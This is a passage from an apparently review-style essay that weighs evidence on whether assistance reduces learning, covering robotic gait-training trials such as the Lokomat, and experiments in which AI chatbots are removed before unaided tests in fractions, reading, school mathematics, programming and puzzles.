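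People's accuracy declined over the seven attempts without the robot, whichever way they had learned, and they drifted towards a different path of their own. Judging a training method by the first unaided attempt can therefore be misleading. Both methods relied on demonstrations by the robot, so the experiment didn't compare either method with ordinary practice. The researchers also didn't test anyone on a later day.

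*Learning a locomotor task* (Marchal-Crespo, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) compared guidance with ways of making practice harder. A robot moved one leg of each of 22 healthy people in a stepping motion, and they had to learn to move the other leg in time with it. They practised in four ways: with guidance, where the robot moved both legs; with no interference; with forces that enlarged their errors; and with short random pushes. After each kind of practice, they stepped for 100 seconds without guidance. Across the whole group, only practice with random pushes led to significantly smaller errors than practice with guidance. The researchers concluded that training that reduces errors, or at least doesn't enlarge them, limits learning.

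The design can't support that conclusion. Everyone had guidance first, so the test after it was also their first unaided attempt at the task, and by the later tests they had practised more. Muscle activity was lowest during guidance, but the researchers had told people to keep both legs passive, so this doesn't show that they were slacking. The less skilled half improved after practising with enlarged errors and after practising with no interference. But the researchers chose this half for its poor scores on the first test, and people who score unusually badly once tend to do better next time anyway.

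Help can also change what learners see without guiding their movements. In *Visual assistance may impede sensorimotor learning during gamified rehabilitation exercises*, Huang, Elangovan and colleagues (2025) had 24 people steer an aeroplane in a game by rotating their wrist. For half of them, the game constantly shifted the plane towards its ideal position, so the screen no longer matched their wrist movements. The others had normal control unless they strayed too far and met an invisible barrier. Huang and colleagues expected the constant help to do more harm, but neither group learned the wrist skill. Because nobody practised without assistance, it is unclear whether the help prevented learning or the task was too hard to learn in the time.

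### When guidance helps

The best evidence in favour of guidance comes from research on steering. In *A robotic wheelchair trainer*, Marchal-Crespo, Furumasu and Reinkensmeyer (2010) randomly divided 22 children without disabilities into two groups, who drove a powered wheelchair along a line on the floor for ten minutes. One group's joystick pushed the child's hand in the right direction, with more force for larger errors. The push weakened with practice, so by the end of seven and a half guided minutes a given error produced only about a fifth of the original force. Both groups drove without guidance at the end, and the children who had been guided improved significantly more.

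A simple version of the guidance hypothesis predicts the opposite. Marchal-Crespo and colleagues had designed the guidance to anticipate bends, because a driver has to start turning before the wheelchair reaches them. In their earlier simulator experiments, adults who had guidance only as needed learned to steer better than those who had none, apparently because they learned when to begin a turn. A beginner could take a long time to discover that alone.

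The wheelchair experiment also has weaknesses. The joystick vibrated when children cut a corner, but only for the guided group, so some of the benefit may have come from this warning rather than the guidance. The final test followed within minutes, too soon to show whether the children retained what they had learned. Both groups were small, and a positive result from 22 children deserves the same caution as a result that supports the guidance hypothesis.

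Less skilled learners may gain more from guidance. They did in the adult steering experiments, and Marchal-Crespo, Schneider and colleagues cite a similar result from a pinball-like timing game, in which less skilled players learned more with guidance and more skilled players learned more when a robot enlarged their errors. A weak player who misses by a wide margin may need help to experience a well-timed shot at all, while the same help leaves a strong player little to correct. But in the stepping experiment, the less skilled people seemed to learn most from enlarged errors. Stepping in time is much simpler than pinball, so even they may have been able to correct their mistakes without help.

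### The version of the hypothesis that survives

Help seems to harm learning when it takes over something the learner will later have to do alone and leaves too little opportunity to practise it. This fits the experiments better than the broader claim that people generally retain more when they get less frequent feedback, which is too poorly supported to use as a rule.

Schmidt and Bjork came close to this position in 1992. They argued that good practice exercises the mental processes a person will need in the test, even if practice looks quite different from the test. They also rejected the idea that every extra difficulty improves learning. On this view, a student waiting for a graph benefits from having to judge each attempt, and a child can benefit from joystick guidance that fades because the child gradually takes over the steering.

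The same may be true of mental work. Schmidt and Bjork cite a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Anderson on learning the programming language LISP, in which people who received feedback less often did worse in practice but retained more. Programming is much closer to the work people now do with AI assistants than moving a lever is, but one experiment on feedback frequency is weak evidence when others have not held up well.

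Like the original hypothesis, the narrower claim is easy to fit to any result after the fact. In a fair test, researchers would specify beforehand which step learners need to practise, then give two groups equal amounts of help, with only one group's help covering that step. They would test both groups unaided at least a day later. If the effect is as small as the feedback experiments suggest, they would need several hundred people in each group.

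## Robotic gait training: effort and recovery

People relearning to walk after a stroke or a spinal cord injury usually train for weeks, and a robot can do much of the walking for them. Researchers have measured both how hard these patients work in the robot and how well they later walk without it. Studies of gait training can therefore help show whether people slack even when they badly need the skill, and whether heavy assistance reduces their recovery.

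### How the Lokomat moves a patient's legs

Patients relearn walking by practising it, but some can barely move their legs. A harness over a treadmill can carry part of their weight, but two or three therapists may have to move the legs by hand. Engineers developed robots in the late 1990s to take over this work. The Lokomat, one of the most widely used, is a pair of motorised leg braces (Schück, Labruyère and colleagues, 2012, *Feasibility and effects of patient-cooperative robot-aided gait training*). Motors at the hips and knees bend and straighten the patient's legs in time with the treadmill.

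The first gait robots used *position control*. The computer stores the path of a normal step, and the motors hold the legs closely to it. Schück and colleagues call such controllers "blind" to the patient. If a patient tries to swing a leg faster, the robot resists just as it would a push in the wrong direction. If the patient does nothing, the robot still moves the legs through a well-formed step.

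Later versions let the therapist lower the *guidance force*, which acts like a spring between the leg and the programmed path. At 100% the spring is stiff and the leg has to follow the path. At lower settings the leg can stray, so the patient's own effort visibly affects its movement.

### How hard patients work in the robot

Muscles need oxygen to keep working, so a person's oxygen intake is a fair measure of whole-body effort. Electrodes on the skin can also record when and how strongly individual muscles are active.

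In 2006 Israel and colleagues studied people with incomplete spinal cord injuries, in which some signals still pass the injury. They compared walking in the Lokomat with treadmill walking in which therapists helped only as needed. Hornby, one of the researchers, reports in *Rethinking the tools in the toolbox* (2022) that patients used less energy in the robot even when standing still, and that the difference was larger when they walked.

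When the researchers also encouraged patients to work as hard as they could, patients in the robot at first used as much energy as they did when walking with a therapist. But their energy use fell over the ten minutes, and their muscles were active in an abnormal pattern as the leg swung forward. Hornby takes the fall in energy use as support for slacking. It does look like slacking, but the patients may also have been getting tired.

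Fenuta and Hicks (2014), in *Metabolic Demand and Muscle Activation during Different Forms of Bodyweight Supported Locomotion*, found that asking patients to work hard in the Lokomat, a gait-training robot, did not eliminate the difference in effort between walking with and without it. Seven men with incomplete spinal cord injuries walked without the robot, both on a treadmill and over ground in a harness, and six of them also walked in the Lokomat. Each man had the same share of his weight supported in every condition. For the Lokomat sessions, the researchers set the guidance force to 100% and asked the men to contribute as much as possible.

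| How the men walked | Oxygen uptake (% of peak) | Heart rate (% of peak) | Exertion felt in heart and breathing (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the Lokomat | 30 | 67 | 0.5 |
| On the treadmill, no robot | 53 | 81 | 3.7 |
| Over ground in a harness | 55 | 85 | 3.8 |

The exertion ratings are odd, given that the men were supposed to be trying as hard as they could. Fenuta and Hicks raise the possibility that the men stopped trying, or that the robot left them nothing useful to do. The men also chose their own walking speeds, which may account for some of the difference. Their muscle activity did not differ significantly between the devices.

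Low energy use alone does not show that a patient is slacking, because the robot also makes walking easier. Hornby points out that swinging the legs takes only about 10% of the energy of upright walking. Most of the rest goes into holding the body up, pushing it forward and keeping it balanced. The Lokomat restrains the pelvis, so a patient has less need to push forward and little chance of toppling sideways. A patient could therefore use much less energy from the first step while still working fully at what remains. Hornby adds that lowering the guidance force barely changes energy use, which suggests that the restraints account for more of the reduction than the moving braces do.

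Slacking is gradual, so the decline over ten minutes in the 2006 study is better evidence of it than any low average. But tiredness could also explain the decline, and the two can't be told apart without measuring what the patients could still have done at the end.

Schück and colleagues compared four patients' muscle activity with a normal pattern taken from 16 healthy people. The patients' activity was significantly further from this pattern under position control than when they walked on the treadmill without the robot. They also tended to rate position control as less tiring, though with only four patients this difference was not significant. Schück and colleagues attributed both results to slacking. But a patient whose muscles fire at the wrong moments is also practising the wrong coordination, and might learn less however hard they work.

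### Two trials in which robot-trained patients gained less

Two randomised trials compared training on the Lokomat with training by therapists, then measured how fast patients walked over ground without the robot.

Hidler, Nichols and colleagues (2009), in *Multicenter randomized clinical trial evaluating the effectiveness of the Lokomat*, gave 63 people who had recently had a stroke 24 sessions of either Lokomat training or conventional gait training. According to figures that Schück and colleagues collected, comfortable walking speed rose over eight weeks by 0.12 metres per second in the Lokomat group and by 0.25 in the conventional group. The gap was already there after four weeks, when the gains were 0.06 and 0.18.

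This is a large difference, but the physiotherapy database PEDro rates the trial's methods at 5 out of 10. The people who enrolled patients could have known which group came next, the assessors knew who had trained with the robot, and the researchers did not analyse all patients in the groups they were first assigned to. An assessor who expects one group to do better can easily encourage its patients a little more during a walking test.

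The conventional group received different training as well as different help. Koopman, van Asseldonk and van der Kooij (2013), in *Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training*, relay the suggestion that conventional training was more effective because it was more varied. If so, Lokomat patients may have gained less because their practice was monotonous rather than because the robot helped too much.

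*Enhanced gait-related improvements after therapist- versus robotic-assisted locomotor training* (Hornby, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) compared the two kinds of training in 48 people with long-standing strokes who could already walk. Everyone had twelve half-hour sessions on a treadmill at similar speeds. The Lokomat guided one group through symmetrical steps, and a single therapist helped the other group by hand, only as needed.

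Walking speed rose by 0.07 metres per second with the robot and by 0.13 with a therapist. The therapist group also had a larger increase in the time they could stand on the weaker leg during a step. Most natural recovery happens in the first few months after a stroke, so these gains probably came from the training. The gains also seem to have lasted, since The Daily Star's *Human touch helps stroke survivors regain mobility* reported that patients kept them for up to six months.

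Gains varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 0.07 in the robot group and 0.11 in the therapist group. If the gains followed a bell curve, about one in five patients in the robot group improved more than the average patient in the therapist group.

In both trials, both groups walked faster at the end than at the beginning, so the robot didn't cause a skill loss on average. The robot groups learned less than the groups helped by people, but neither trial had a group that practised without help for comparison.

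Engineers originally chose to guide patients' legs strictly because they hoped that repeating a correct step would teach patients to produce it. *Effect of exoskeleton-assisted Body Weight-Supported Treadmill Training on gait function* (Yamamoto, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which Lewek and colleagues measured how consistently 19 stroke patients coordinated the hip and knee. Patients whose therapists allowed their steps to vary became significantly more consistent, but those guided by the Lokomat did not. This fits the idea that learners need to make and correct their own errors, although the 19 patients were a small subgroup of a larger trial.

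The two main trials don't show that reduced effort caused the shortfall. Hornby and colleagues varied little besides the amount of help, but the Lokomat also restrained the pelvis, and therapists can encourage patients as well as help lift their legs. The evidence is also not fully independent, because Hornby was an author of both trials and the 2006 effort study. However, Hornby cites a third trial, by Field-Fote and Roach, that found a similar result in people with spinal cord injuries.

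### Why the pooled results look better

The wider evidence is more favourable to robots. *Electromechanical-assisted training for walking after stroke* (2025), a Cochrane review, pooled 101 randomised trials with 4,224 people. Its main outcome was whether patients could walk 15 metres without supervision or help, with a cane if they liked. Adding a gait-training device to physiotherapy raised the odds of this by 65% (odds ratio 1.65, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.25). If 50 out of 100 patients would walk independently after physiotherapy alone, about 62 would do so with a device added.

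On average, patients who used the devices walked only 0.05 metres per second faster and 11 metres farther in six minutes. Both differences were statistically significant, but the reviewers concluded that the devices don't increase walking distance and probably don't increase speed, presumably because the gains were too small to matter much to patients.

Whether the gain in independence lasts is uncertain. Only eight trials, with 569 people, tested for it again later. The odds ratio was almost unchanged at 1.64, but the confidence interval ran from 0.77 to 3.48. The benefit may well have persisted, but the data are also compatible with no benefit or a modest disadvantage.

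This review and the two Lokomat trials can both be right, partly because they made different comparisons. Most of the review's results concern devices used together with physiotherapy. Hornby argues that trials favourable to robots often compared them with therapy that included little walking, so patients in the robot took more steps. Even if a step in a robot taught half as much as a step with a therapist, a patient who took three times as many would still learn more. Hornby and colleagues had removed this advantage by giving both groups the same amount of treadmill practice.

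Yamamoto and colleagues found the same pattern in 11 randomised trials of treadmill exoskeletons for people with long-standing strokes. In ten of them, patients walked better after robot training, but no better than after the same kind of training from therapists. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that patients may benefit from the assistance itself, whether or not a robot provides it.

The severity of a patient's walking impairment matters too. Both Lokomat trials enrolled people who could already walk, but Schück and colleagues note that robotic training tended to do better in trials with more patients who couldn't. Slow walkers can already practise, but people who can't take a step get hardly any practice without a lot of help. In the 2008 trial, the patients with milder impairments gained the most walking speed.

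The review's two main outcomes probably reflect this difference. Only people who can't yet walk independently can gain that ability, so the result for independent walking mostly concerns the more severely affected, while average walking speed covers everyone. The reviewers urge caution because some trials enrolled people who could already walk independently.

The review also combined very different machines. Some devices move footplates under the patient's feet and leave the hips and knees free. *Towards more effective robotic gait training for stroke rehabilitation* describes a trial of one such device, the Gait Trainer. Patients who used it and patients who practised walking over ground both improved their walking more than patients who had only conventional therapy. The Gait Trainer patients rated their exertion lower than the overground walkers did, so feeling less effort did not stop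 them from benefiting. The pooled odds ratio can't be used to determine how well the Lokomat in particular works.

But these differences don't explain every conflicting result. In 2023, *Robotic versus Conventional Overground Gait Training in Subacute Stroke Survivors* reported nearly the opposite of what Hidler and colleagues had found. Patients who had recently had a stroke trained with either a Lokomat or a footplate machine, and their walking speed rose twice as much as it did with conventional training. A newer Lokomat may have helped, or conventional training may have been quite different in the two studies.

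### Looking for reliance directly

Patients who come to rely on a robot should do worse than before when it suddenly stops helping. Hasson, Manczurowsky and colleagues (2023), in *Neurorehabilitation robotics*, give the example of a robot that pulls the leg up at every step. The patient may get used to the pull and then step lower than usual when it disappears.

Koopman and colleagues tested whether people let a robot lift their feet for them instead of doing it themselves. Their robot acted like a spring that lifted the ankle whenever it was below a target height. Twelve healthy people and six stroke survivors walked with this support, and seven times during the first 115 steps the robot withdrew it without warning for three steps. On those steps, someone who had been relying on the robot would lift the foot less high than they did before the experiment.

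Nobody showed clear signs of relying on the support. When it stopped, step height returned to its earlier level in both groups, with no significant drop below it. The researchers then left the support on for 50 steps in a row for the healthy group, and still saw no change in step height that would suggest people were making less effort.

This counts against a strong version of the slacking rule. If effort fell by 5% at every step, 50 steps would remove more than 90% of it. But Koopman and colleagues used fairly soft springs, which left some error to keep people working. They also suggest that people may not dare to slack when a low step could trip them. In the error-and-effort cost, fear of tripping would give each error more weight.

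The stroke survivors had another reason to keep working, because a screen showed them the height of each step and the target. Koopman and colleagues think this feedback may have prevented reliance on the robot. They also mention an experiment in which healthy adults learned to change their step height. The change lasted up to two hours with both physical guidance and visual feedback, but no more than ten minutes with either alone. Physical guidance can evidently support learning, at least when learners can also see how they are doing.

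A single session with six patients can't rule out slacking over weeks of Lokomat training. The experiment does show that people don't automatically come to rely on every kind of physical help, even when they receive it at every step.

Limited evidence suggests that less impaired patients might lose the most. The few stroke survivors who slacked significantly in Casadio and colleagues' model were the least impaired, and less impaired patients also had the most speed to gain in the 2008 Lokomat trial. But these findings come from different patients, so they don't link slacking to recovery in the same person. To test that link, researchers would have to record effort throughout training and check whether the patients whose effort fell most also recovered least.

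### Whether better robots would fix the problem

Reinkensmeyer, who helped develop the theory of slacking, still considers slacking a serious risk but doesn't think it is a reason to reject robotic therapy. In 2026 he wrote that he knew of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than a comparison. One used an early Lokomat with no active measures against slacking, and the other used a robot that moved the wrists of passive patients. Hornby cites three such trials just for walking, so Reinkensmeyer's count seems low.

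He estimates that roughly 30% of patients get a clinically significant benefit from robotic rehabilitation and describes the average benefit as modest, as it is for every existing form of movement therapy. He sees the main attraction of robots as that they could let patients practise far more than therapists have time for. He wants robots that adapt their help so that patients have to keep contributing.

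Hornby doubts adjusting the help will be enough. Trials with newer control methods, including ones that guide the legs less strictly, have found no extra benefit for mobility. If the main trouble is that the machine holds the patient upright and steady, improving how it moves the legs won't help much. Hornby would use such robots, if at all, only very early in the recovery of severely disabled patients, and would get those patients out of the device as soon as possible. A 2020 clinical guideline that he led recommended against robotic treadmill training.

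Reinkensmeyer's explanation predicts that a Lokomat that keeps patients working should be as effective as a therapist, even with the pelvis restrained, while Hornby's predicts that it won't be. A trial could test this by giving every patient the same amount of practice and measuring energy use throughout. For patients who can already walk, the results so far tend to support Hornby's explanation.

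### What carries over to mental skills

The Lokomat trials are a real example of what people fear from AI assistants. The machine worked correctly and its users improved, but in two trials they gained less unaided ability than people who had another kind of help. Researchers could see this shortfall only by comparing the two groups.

The more successful patients in these trials had help from therapists, so the trials don't support leaving learners to struggle alone. The therapist in the 2008 trial would be most like a tutor who steps in only when a student gets stuck, and the robot most like a chatbot that writes out every line of the solution. The Cochrane review also makes it plausible that heavy help could benefit a beginner who can't start a task. Neither result shows how large the effects would be for mental skills, so a robot halving a patient's gain in speed doesn't mean a chatbot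 would halve what a student learns.

Effort is harder to compare between gait training and chatbot use. Patients saved energy largely because a machine held their bodies up, which has no obvious mental counterpart. A patient under position control also can't refuse the robot's help, while someone using a chatbot decides what to ask for and when. As the Gait Trainer patients illustrate, students' reports that a chatbot makes their work feel easier are poor evidence on their own that they are learning less.

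The trials also can't show whether experts lose skills they already have, because every patient was trying to recover a damaged ability. An experienced programmer who delegates routine work is more like a healthy walker who lets a robot move their legs every day for months, and none of the trials studied that.

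## Experiments that remove the AI in the same session

The quickest way to find out whether an AI assistant leaves people less able is to take it away partway through a session and test everyone alone a few minutes later. Researchers have done this with fractions, reading, school mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. People who had the AI usually did worse on the test than people who had worked without it, but most of the gaps were modest.

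### Scores after the chatbot disappears

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 participants got twelve fraction problems. They could skip any problem and earned $2.60 however well they did. One group had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5, until the last three problems, and the other worked alone throughout. On those last three, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

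A skipped problem counted as unsolved, so part of the gap comes from people giving up. But the AI group also did worse on the problems they attempted, solving about 71% of them, compared with about 83% for the other group.

This experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues point out. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this filter by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the filter removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had the chatbot. The group that worked alone therefore lost many more of its weakest members than the AI group did.

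That could explain the whole gap. If everyone the researchers excluded had scored zero on the last three problems, the full groups would have averaged about 55% for people who had used the chatbot and 54% for people who had worked alone. Zero is an extreme assumption, and if the excluded people had solved a fifth of the problems, the group that worked alone would still be ahead by about four points. Either way, 17 points is probably far too high an estimate of the effect.

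In the second experiment, 667 people first tried three easy problems without help, and Liu and colleagues excluded those who got none right. Everyone now went through this screening before the chatbot appeared, and it excluded about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the group without AI. The researchers also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, then removed it before the test, so that both groups lost something from the screen.

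With these changes, the AI group's solve rate was only six points lower than the other group's (71% against 77%, or 0.2 standard deviations). Skip rates no longer differed significantly, at 10% against 7%. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the gap in solve rates was about the same, 78% against 85%. So the chatbot does seem to have lowered scores, but by about a third as much as the first experiment suggested.

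The improved version still treated the groups slightly differently. The instructions strongly encouraged people working alone to use pen and paper and take their time, but told people with the chatbot to use it for help. Someone who starts the test with pen, paper and some written working already in front of them has an advantage unrelated to skill. One of the three test problems also exactly repeated a practice problem, which people without the chatbot had already had to work out themselves.

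The third experiment tested reading instead of arithmetic. For each question, participants read two short texts that disagreed and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. The 201 participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. After exclusions, the AI group got 76% of the last three right and the other group 89%. The AI group also skipped 8% of them, compared with 1% in the other group, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

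The reading result makes it unlikely that the effect is limited to fractions. It doesn't show that anyone became a worse reader in fifteen minutes, because the questions all followed much the same pattern and people who had worked through five of them alone had more chance to learn how to answer them.

### Whether the AI's mistakes are to blame

A chatbot could lower test scores simply by teaching people wrong methods. Liu and colleagues largely avoided this in the fraction experiments by giving their chatbot the solution to every problem. It could plausibly have happened in a large school trial that used an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4.

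*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in mathematics sessions for nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute sessions in one semester. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

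The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some students had only their books and notes. Others also had a laptop with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, much like ChatGPT. A third group had a GPT-4 tutor instructed to ask what the student had tried so far, give hints, and never provide the full solution. The table shows approximate scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as earlier grades.

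| Practised with | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. Park and colleagues used the 17% deficit as a rate of forgetting in their model, but it is only about five points out of 100. That is about 0.2 standard deviations, the same as in the second fraction experiment.

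Students who used the tutor scored an estimated 0.4 points lower in the exam than students who had practised from their books, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the tutor probably did less harm than the plain chatbot. But students who more than doubled their practice scores with the tutor did no better in the exam than those who had used their books.

In the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time. In 42% of cases the reasoning was wrong, and in 8% only the arithmetic was wrong.

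The tutor rarely made mistakes, because the researchers had put the correct solution in its instructions, along with errors that teachers expected students to make. It therefore differed from the plain chatbot in accuracy as well as in giving hints. The difference in accuracy probably explains most of the tutor's lead in practice scores. In the researchers' regression, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by about 36 points on problems it always got right, compared with 34 for the tutor.

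Bastani and colleagues argue that the plain chatbot's mistakes don't explain the exam deficit. If its wrong methods had misled students, the chatbot should have done more harm on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong. They found no significant evidence of this for reasoning errors. They also found that arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as reasoning errors did, although students should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. They conclude that students were mostly copying answers and using the chatbot as a "crutch".

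Their figures support a weaker version of this. For a problem that the chatbot always got right, the regression estimates an exam deficit of 3.5 points, though the uncertainty range includes zero. Adding the estimated effects of the chatbot's mistakes brings the total to about 5.5 points. By these estimates, errors account for roughly a third of the harm and copying could account for the rest, but the split is very uncertain. Either way, the chatbot was wrong half the time, so the results are a poor guide to the effects of an assistant that is nearly always right.

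The students didn't notice the harm. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better than they had. A school that relied on student surveys would have concluded that the plain chatbot did no harm and the tutor helped.

### Practice that the assistant takes away

If copying is the problem, people should learn less of whatever the assistant does for them. Programming is a good place to test this because researchers can record which steps people do themselves.

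In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half of them also had a chatbot that could see their code and write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

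Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme included the research, reports that people who had used the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so the chatbot group learned less rather than lost a skill. They finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be due to chance, although four of the 26 people without the chatbot ran out of time on the second task.

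The headline figure for this gap is also 17%, but here it is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the chatbot group scored about a quarter lower, a much larger deficit than in the school trial. Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17.

With 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The groups may also have differed slightly in skill at the start. Beforehand, six people in the group without the chatbot had a perfect score on a short test of asynchronous programming, the general skill that Trio requires, compared with three in the other group.

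In the recordings, the typical person without the chatbot ran into three errors while programming, compared with one for the typical person who had it. Some of these errors were mistyped names, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, which the quiz later tested. The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think people learned from having to fix their own errors, which is plausible, though they didn't plan this part of the analysis in advance.

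Some people typed out the chatbot's code line by line instead of pasting it. They took longer but scored about the same on the quiz as people who pasted it.

Students who get less practice because they use AI also remember less of their work. In an experiment described in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students without AI spent 11.4 minutes on one task, and students with it spent 5.9. Straight after the session, 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 48% of those who had used it. Remembering a line is not the same as being able to write one, and students who had accepted AI-written code had fewer lines of their own to remember.

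In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had used an AI code generator did about as well as other beginners on a test immediately after losing access to it. During training, though, they also had to modify code by hand after each task on which they could use the generator. This may have given them enough practice to prevent a shortfall.

Access to an assistant can even raise unaided scores. Fan describes a supervised trial of 211 people, by Contractor and Reyes, in which access raised these scores by 0.27 standard deviations. A chatbot can explain things in addition to doing them, and explanations may matter more for learning facts and concepts than for practising a procedure.

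In experiments like these, participants assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. In the first pilot for the Trio experiment, 35% of these participants did, and around 25% still did in the second pilot after strict warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other tools and required answers as fractions, to make calculators less convenient. If some people in Liu and colleagues' comparison group used a chatbot throughout the test, that group's scores would be too high and the measured harm too large.

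### Charging for help

Researchers can vary the burden of asking an assistant for help, which is easier than ordering people to rely on it more or less. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, did this with puzzles in which people used five clues to put six objects in order. The simulated assistant was always right, so assistant errors can't explain any of the results.

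Participants solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again for about eight minutes. In the middle phase, one group had no assistant. The other two could click a button to reveal the correct position of one randomly chosen object. Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents, and each click cost 0.1 points (1.5 cents) in one group and 0.18 points (2.7 cents) in the other.

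In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, people asked for help 6.7 times on average when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive. The experiment measured skill as the number of objects a person placed correctly per minute. Between the first and last phases, skill rose by 1.95 with no assistant, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help.

This is the order we would expect from lost practice, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help passes only a lenient, one-sided test for harm that allows a 10% risk of a false alarm. In the usual two-sided test, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five.

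Accuracy in the last phase was almost identical in all three groups, but people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had received none and 87 for people who had paid more for it. If the cheap help did harm, it slowed people down without making them err more often.

The experiment may have been too small to detect much. Of the 82 people with access to the assistant, 33 never used it, which left few people whose practice had changed. Wu and colleagues also excluded eight people whose reported AI use didn't match the logs. That rule could hardly exclude anyone without the assistant, so it risks the same kind of imbalance as the filter in the first fraction experiment, though on a smaller scale.

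### People who wanted answers and people who wanted hints

In several of these experiments, the harm appears concentrated among people who asked the AI for answers. Liu and colleagues asked the AI group in their second fraction experiment how they had mainly used the chatbot. The table compares their unaided results with those of people who had no chatbot. The last column shows how each group's solve rate changed from the three easy problems at the start to the three test problems.

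| Main use of the chatbot | Share of AI group | Solved | Skipped | Change from start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% | −11 |
| To get hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% | +5 |
| Not used | 12% | 89% | 7% | +11 |
| No chatbot available | – | 77% | 7% | +1 |

The researchers randomly assigned only access to the chatbot, and people chose how to use it. Those who asked for hints may already have differed from those who asked for answers, so the comparison doesn't establish that people should ask for hints.

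The people who ignored the chatbot show that this happened. They practised in nearly the same way as people who never had one, yet they solved 89% of the test problems, while the people without a chatbot solved 77%. The chatbot can't have taught them anything, since they didn't use it. They were presumably better at fractions or more determined, or perhaps a few were using some other tool.

When strong people opt out of using the chatbot, the remaining users are weaker on average. The 37 people who opted out here would lower the other AI users' expected score only from 77% to about 75%. But people who asked for hints may also have been stronger than people who asked for answers, and nobody knows by how much.

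The groups' scores on the three easy problems did not differ significantly, and Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the groups started with similar skill and motivation. But three one-step problems measure skill and motivation only very roughly. The 11-point fall among people who wanted answers also does not show a loss of skill, because two of the three test problems were harder than any at the start.

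Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of their 26 chatbot users into six patterns after watching the recordings.

| How people used the chatbot | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
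| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than people without a chatbot, while the twelve in the top three rows averaged about 33%. That difference is hard to dismiss, but the best result in the table comes from two people, and the causation could be reversed. The four people who kept asking the chatbot to fix their code were the slowest and scored lowest, but they may have relied on it because they were lost. Anthropic says this part of the analysis doesn't establish a causal link.

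Wu and colleagues measured how much of each person's puzzle time came before the first request for help. People who waited longer gained more skill, even after adjusting for starting ability, while the number of requests made no difference. Each extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later on, though the estimate only just excludes zero. Wu and colleagues rightly call the link an association, because someone who can already see how to begin a puzzle also has less reason to ask for help early.

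Fan distinguishes the kind of help that researchers assign from the mental work that people then do. Researchers can randomise the help, but a student can let a hint-giving tutor lead them through every step, or check a chatbot's full solution line by line. None of these experiments randomised the mental work.

The school trial comes closest to a fair comparison of hints with answers, because it assigned the chatbots to classes at random. Students with the tutor sent more messages and were much more likely to finish a session without asking for the answer, so the design changed how they worked. But the trial can't show how much of the tutor's better exam result came from the hints and how much from the tutor having the correct solutions. A trial could separate the two by giving both chatbots the same correct solutions and instructing only one to withhold them.

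### What a test minutes later can measure

A lower score just after the AI is removed has at least three possible causes: the task feels harder than it did with the AI, participants missed practice, or they put in less effort.

Liu and colleagues propose a contrast effect, in which people who have just watched a chatbot finish each problem in seconds come to expect that speed and then find working alone harder than they otherwise would. They add that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they are capable of, which could also make them quicker to give up. A pure contrast effect should wear off as people get used to working alone again, but three test problems are too few to show whether it does.

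Missed practice is a better explanation when the material is new, because somebody who has never made a typical Trio error has had no chance to learn how to fix it. Missed practice may also play some part with fractions. Most of the adults had presumably learned the method years ago, and the practice problems would have refreshed it, but the people who used the chatbot got less of this warm-up. Ten minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have destroyed a skill they had known since school.

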